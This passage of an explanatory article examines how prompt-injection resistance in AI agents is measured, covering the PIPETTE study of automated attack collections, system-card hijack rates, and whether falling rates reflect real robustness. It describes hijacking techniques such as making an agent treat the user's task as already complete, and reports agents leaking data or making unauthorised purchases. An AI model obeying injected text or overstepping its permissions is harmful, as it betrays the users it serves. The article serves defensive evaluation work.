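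All 12 defences try either to make a model resist hostile text or to detect that text. CaMeL instead restricts what an agent can do after it has been fooled. None of the 12 does this, so the study isn't evidence against that kind of design.

### When more attacks produce a weaker defence

Developers also use red-teaming to improve their models. They run an automated attacker, collect the attacks that work, and train the model to resist them. Intuitively, a larger collection should produce a more resistant model.

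In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write hostile text. On 560 practice tasks, PISmith hijacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 69% and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33% and collected 4,282.

The researchers trained separate copies of the model on the two collections. They then tested each copy on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training, two of them adaptive. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama 8B, and with a second training method, in which the model learns to imitate what it did when no attack was present. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

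| Model and training method | After training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but only the first difference is large. With 40 tasks, a result of 19 is compatible with a true rate of about 33% to 63%, and a result of 11 with a true rate of about 16% to 43%, so the ranges overlap. On Llama 8B, the two collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so those comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of size.

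The tasks weren't a random sample either. The researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*), so the rates are probably higher than they would be on typical tasks. The study is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but not that larger collections usually make a defence worse.

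He and colleagues think the attack programs kept repeating themselves. Once a program finds a technique that works, such as making the agent treat the user's task as already complete, it can earn more rewards by rewording it for other tasks. Both programs had features meant to encourage variety, but these dealt with wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could satisfy such a measure of variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one technique may learn to resist that technique but remain vulnerable to others.

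To check this explanation, the researchers used a language model to describe the technique behind each successful attack and grouped similar descriptions. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques found so far explained attacks from another source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2. PISmith's score also stopped improving early, even though PISmith kept finding successful attacks.

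PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives its attack program an extra reward for a successful attack that earlier techniques don't explain. Its score on Qwen3-4B reached about 0.6. It also collected the most attacks, 8,299, and training on them gave the best defence in all four set-ups. With reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, for example, the most successful attack hijacked 8 of the 40 tasks. A large collection is therefore not a problem if it is varied.

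This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the collections also differed in size and in how the programs had sampled them. He and colleagues acknowledge that repetition may not be the only cause, and they haven't compared their automatic grader's scores with human judgements. Still, a buyer who hears that a vendor tested an agent with thousands of successful attacks should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

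A low success rate can also come from a weak attacker. When He and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign with the kind of search that Nasr and colleagues had used, the attacker succeeded on 12.5% of tasks, compared with 96% in the earlier study. The newer study used a small model, with 4 billion weights, to write the attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues had used Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models. The tasks also differed, and the agent in the newer study may have been too weak to carry out some attacks, since the attacker succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks even without a defence. The whole gap therefore cannot be attributed to the attacker, but neither figure is a fixed property of Meta SecAlign.

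### Figures from the developers' system cards

Developers publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and their results, with each major model. In 2026, several cards included prompt injection success rates for different numbers of attempts, which are much more useful than a single average. The table includes two older Claude models for comparison.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeded |
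|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Gray Swan's earlier benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Agent using a graphical interface, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, summer 2026 | Gray Swan's newer benchmark, 1,130 attacks | 1 | 0.2% |
| | | 15 | 2.0% |
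| GPT-5.6 Sol, predecessor of GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The same, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% |

According to VentureBeat, attackers often hijacked Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, but the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. A company therefore can't assume that a good score for a coding agent applies to its mail assistant.

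Gray Swan runs public competitions, which it calls arenas, where people try to hijack AI agents, and it reuses their attacks in its benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 1,810 curated attacks from two competitions in the first half of 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The attacker gets 15 attempts per scenario, but the attacks come from a fixed collection that existed before Astra's release, and nobody rewrote them after seeing which ones worked on Astra.

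The benchmark for Opus 5 is also a fixed collection. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, according to TechFeed, and it covers 28 scenarios. On this benchmark, Opus 4.8, an earlier model, had a rate of 5.5% after 15 attempts, so Opus 5's 2.0% is a clear improvement. But the two developers used different collections of attacks, so the results don't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

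Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent. No attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If these scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, attacks could still work in up to 2.3% of similar ones, by the rule of three. That limit wouldn't apply to kinds of scenario the test left out.

In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming agent, up from 96.23%. The 0.21% failure rate is per query, so an attacker making 250 independent queries would have about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train its models to resist injection, so Astra may be better prepared for this attacker than for one that works differently.

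The same card also reports failures that occurred without hostile instructions. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous requests, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, much like the situation with the two Marias. It also gave the model its usual policy on when to ask the user for approval. Astra still caused an unintended outcome, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised purchase, in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI deliberately made the cases difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. A company that looks only at the prompt injection figures would miss this risk.

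### Better models or familiar tests

One explanation for the falling rates is that training is making models much harder to hijack. Another is that developers have trained their models on attacks like those in the tests, so the scores improve faster than the models' resistance to new attacks. This can happen without cheating, because successful techniques become public and developers would be careless not to train against them.

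The way testers choose attacks can exaggerate progress even without any training. Suppose two models would each be fooled by a random 1% of hostile emails, chosen independently for each model. A tester collects emails that fool the first model and then tries them on the second. The first model's failure rate on this collection is 100% and the second's is only about 1%, although the two models are equally safe.

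OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in one of its jailbreak tests. Its attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to do worse. Collecting attacks that work on many models reduces the problem, but any collection contains only attacks that someone has already found.

Developers also retire tests when models get nearly perfect scores. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests for this reason, and Anthropic replaced Gray Swan's earlier benchmark because Claude models had almost reached its limit. Harder replacements are better than tests that every model passes, but a nearly perfect score doesn't show whether models are resistant to hijacking in general or only to the attacks in the test.

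Some evidence favours the first explanation. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks with attackers that could read its answers and change their approach over several turns. These attackers were quite different from the ones used in training, but Astra still did better than earlier models. OpenAI ran the test without its production safeguards, so the improvement came from the model itself. However, resistance to jailbreaks doesn't necessarily carry over to hostile text in an email.

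PIPETTE's results also suggest that training can help against new attacks. The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had already trained to rank its instructions. An adaptive search with up to 248 attempts per task, which wasn't part of PIPETTE's training, hijacked 37 of the 40 tasks before that training and 4 afterwards. Memorising particular texts can't explain such a large improvement, although it might have been smaller against a stronger attacker. The researchers ran only one round of attack and training, so they may have missed weaknesses that appear only in the newly trained model.

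Other results fit the second explanation better. He and colleagues tested a model trained with SecOPD, another method of training models to resist prompt injection. Prepared attacks on AgentDojo succeeded about 0.5% of the time, but the adaptive search hijacked 12 of the 40 selected tasks (30%). Some of this gap may come from the choice of tasks, since the prepared attacks covered a much larger set. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The models blocked almost all jailbreaks that only disguised a request in a fixed way, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the models' answers.

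Both explanations are probably partly right. Training has made models harder to hijack, including by some attackers they had never encountered, but rates measured on fixed collections of attacks probably overstate the improvement. To find out by how much, testers would need to compare an old and a new model against both a familiar attacker and an unfamiliar one.

Suppose each attacker gets 250 attempts per task and both hijack the old model on 30% of tasks, but the familiar attacker hijacks the new model on only 2%. If the unfamiliar attacker succeeds on about 3%, the training made the model resistant to attacks well beyond those it was trained on. If the unfamiliar attacker still succeeds on 25%, most of the apparent progress was specific to the familiar attacker.

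For this comparison to be fair, the unfamiliar attackers should start work only after the developer has finished training the new model. They should also develop their attacks separately for each model, because reusing attacks developed against the old model would make the new one look better. Both models need the same tasks, tools, safeguards and attack budget. The testers should publish that budget, including computing power and hours of human work, because a week of attacks may reveal failures that an afternoon would miss.

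The number of attempts needed for a first success would also be informative. If skilled attackers need about 20 attempts to hijack the old model and 2,000 to hijack the new one, the new model is much harder to attack, but a final success rate of 100% for both would not show that difference. Still, 2,000 attempts may cost an automated attacker very little, so the testers should also report how much they spent.

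A company can run a small version of this experiment when it considers a new model for its mail assistant. It can hire testers who had no part in earlier rounds and have them attack both versions of the assistant, half starting with the old model and half with the new, so that practice doesn't favour either. If they hijack both versions in about the same time, a better score on the new model's system card gives the company little reason to grant the assistant more permissions.
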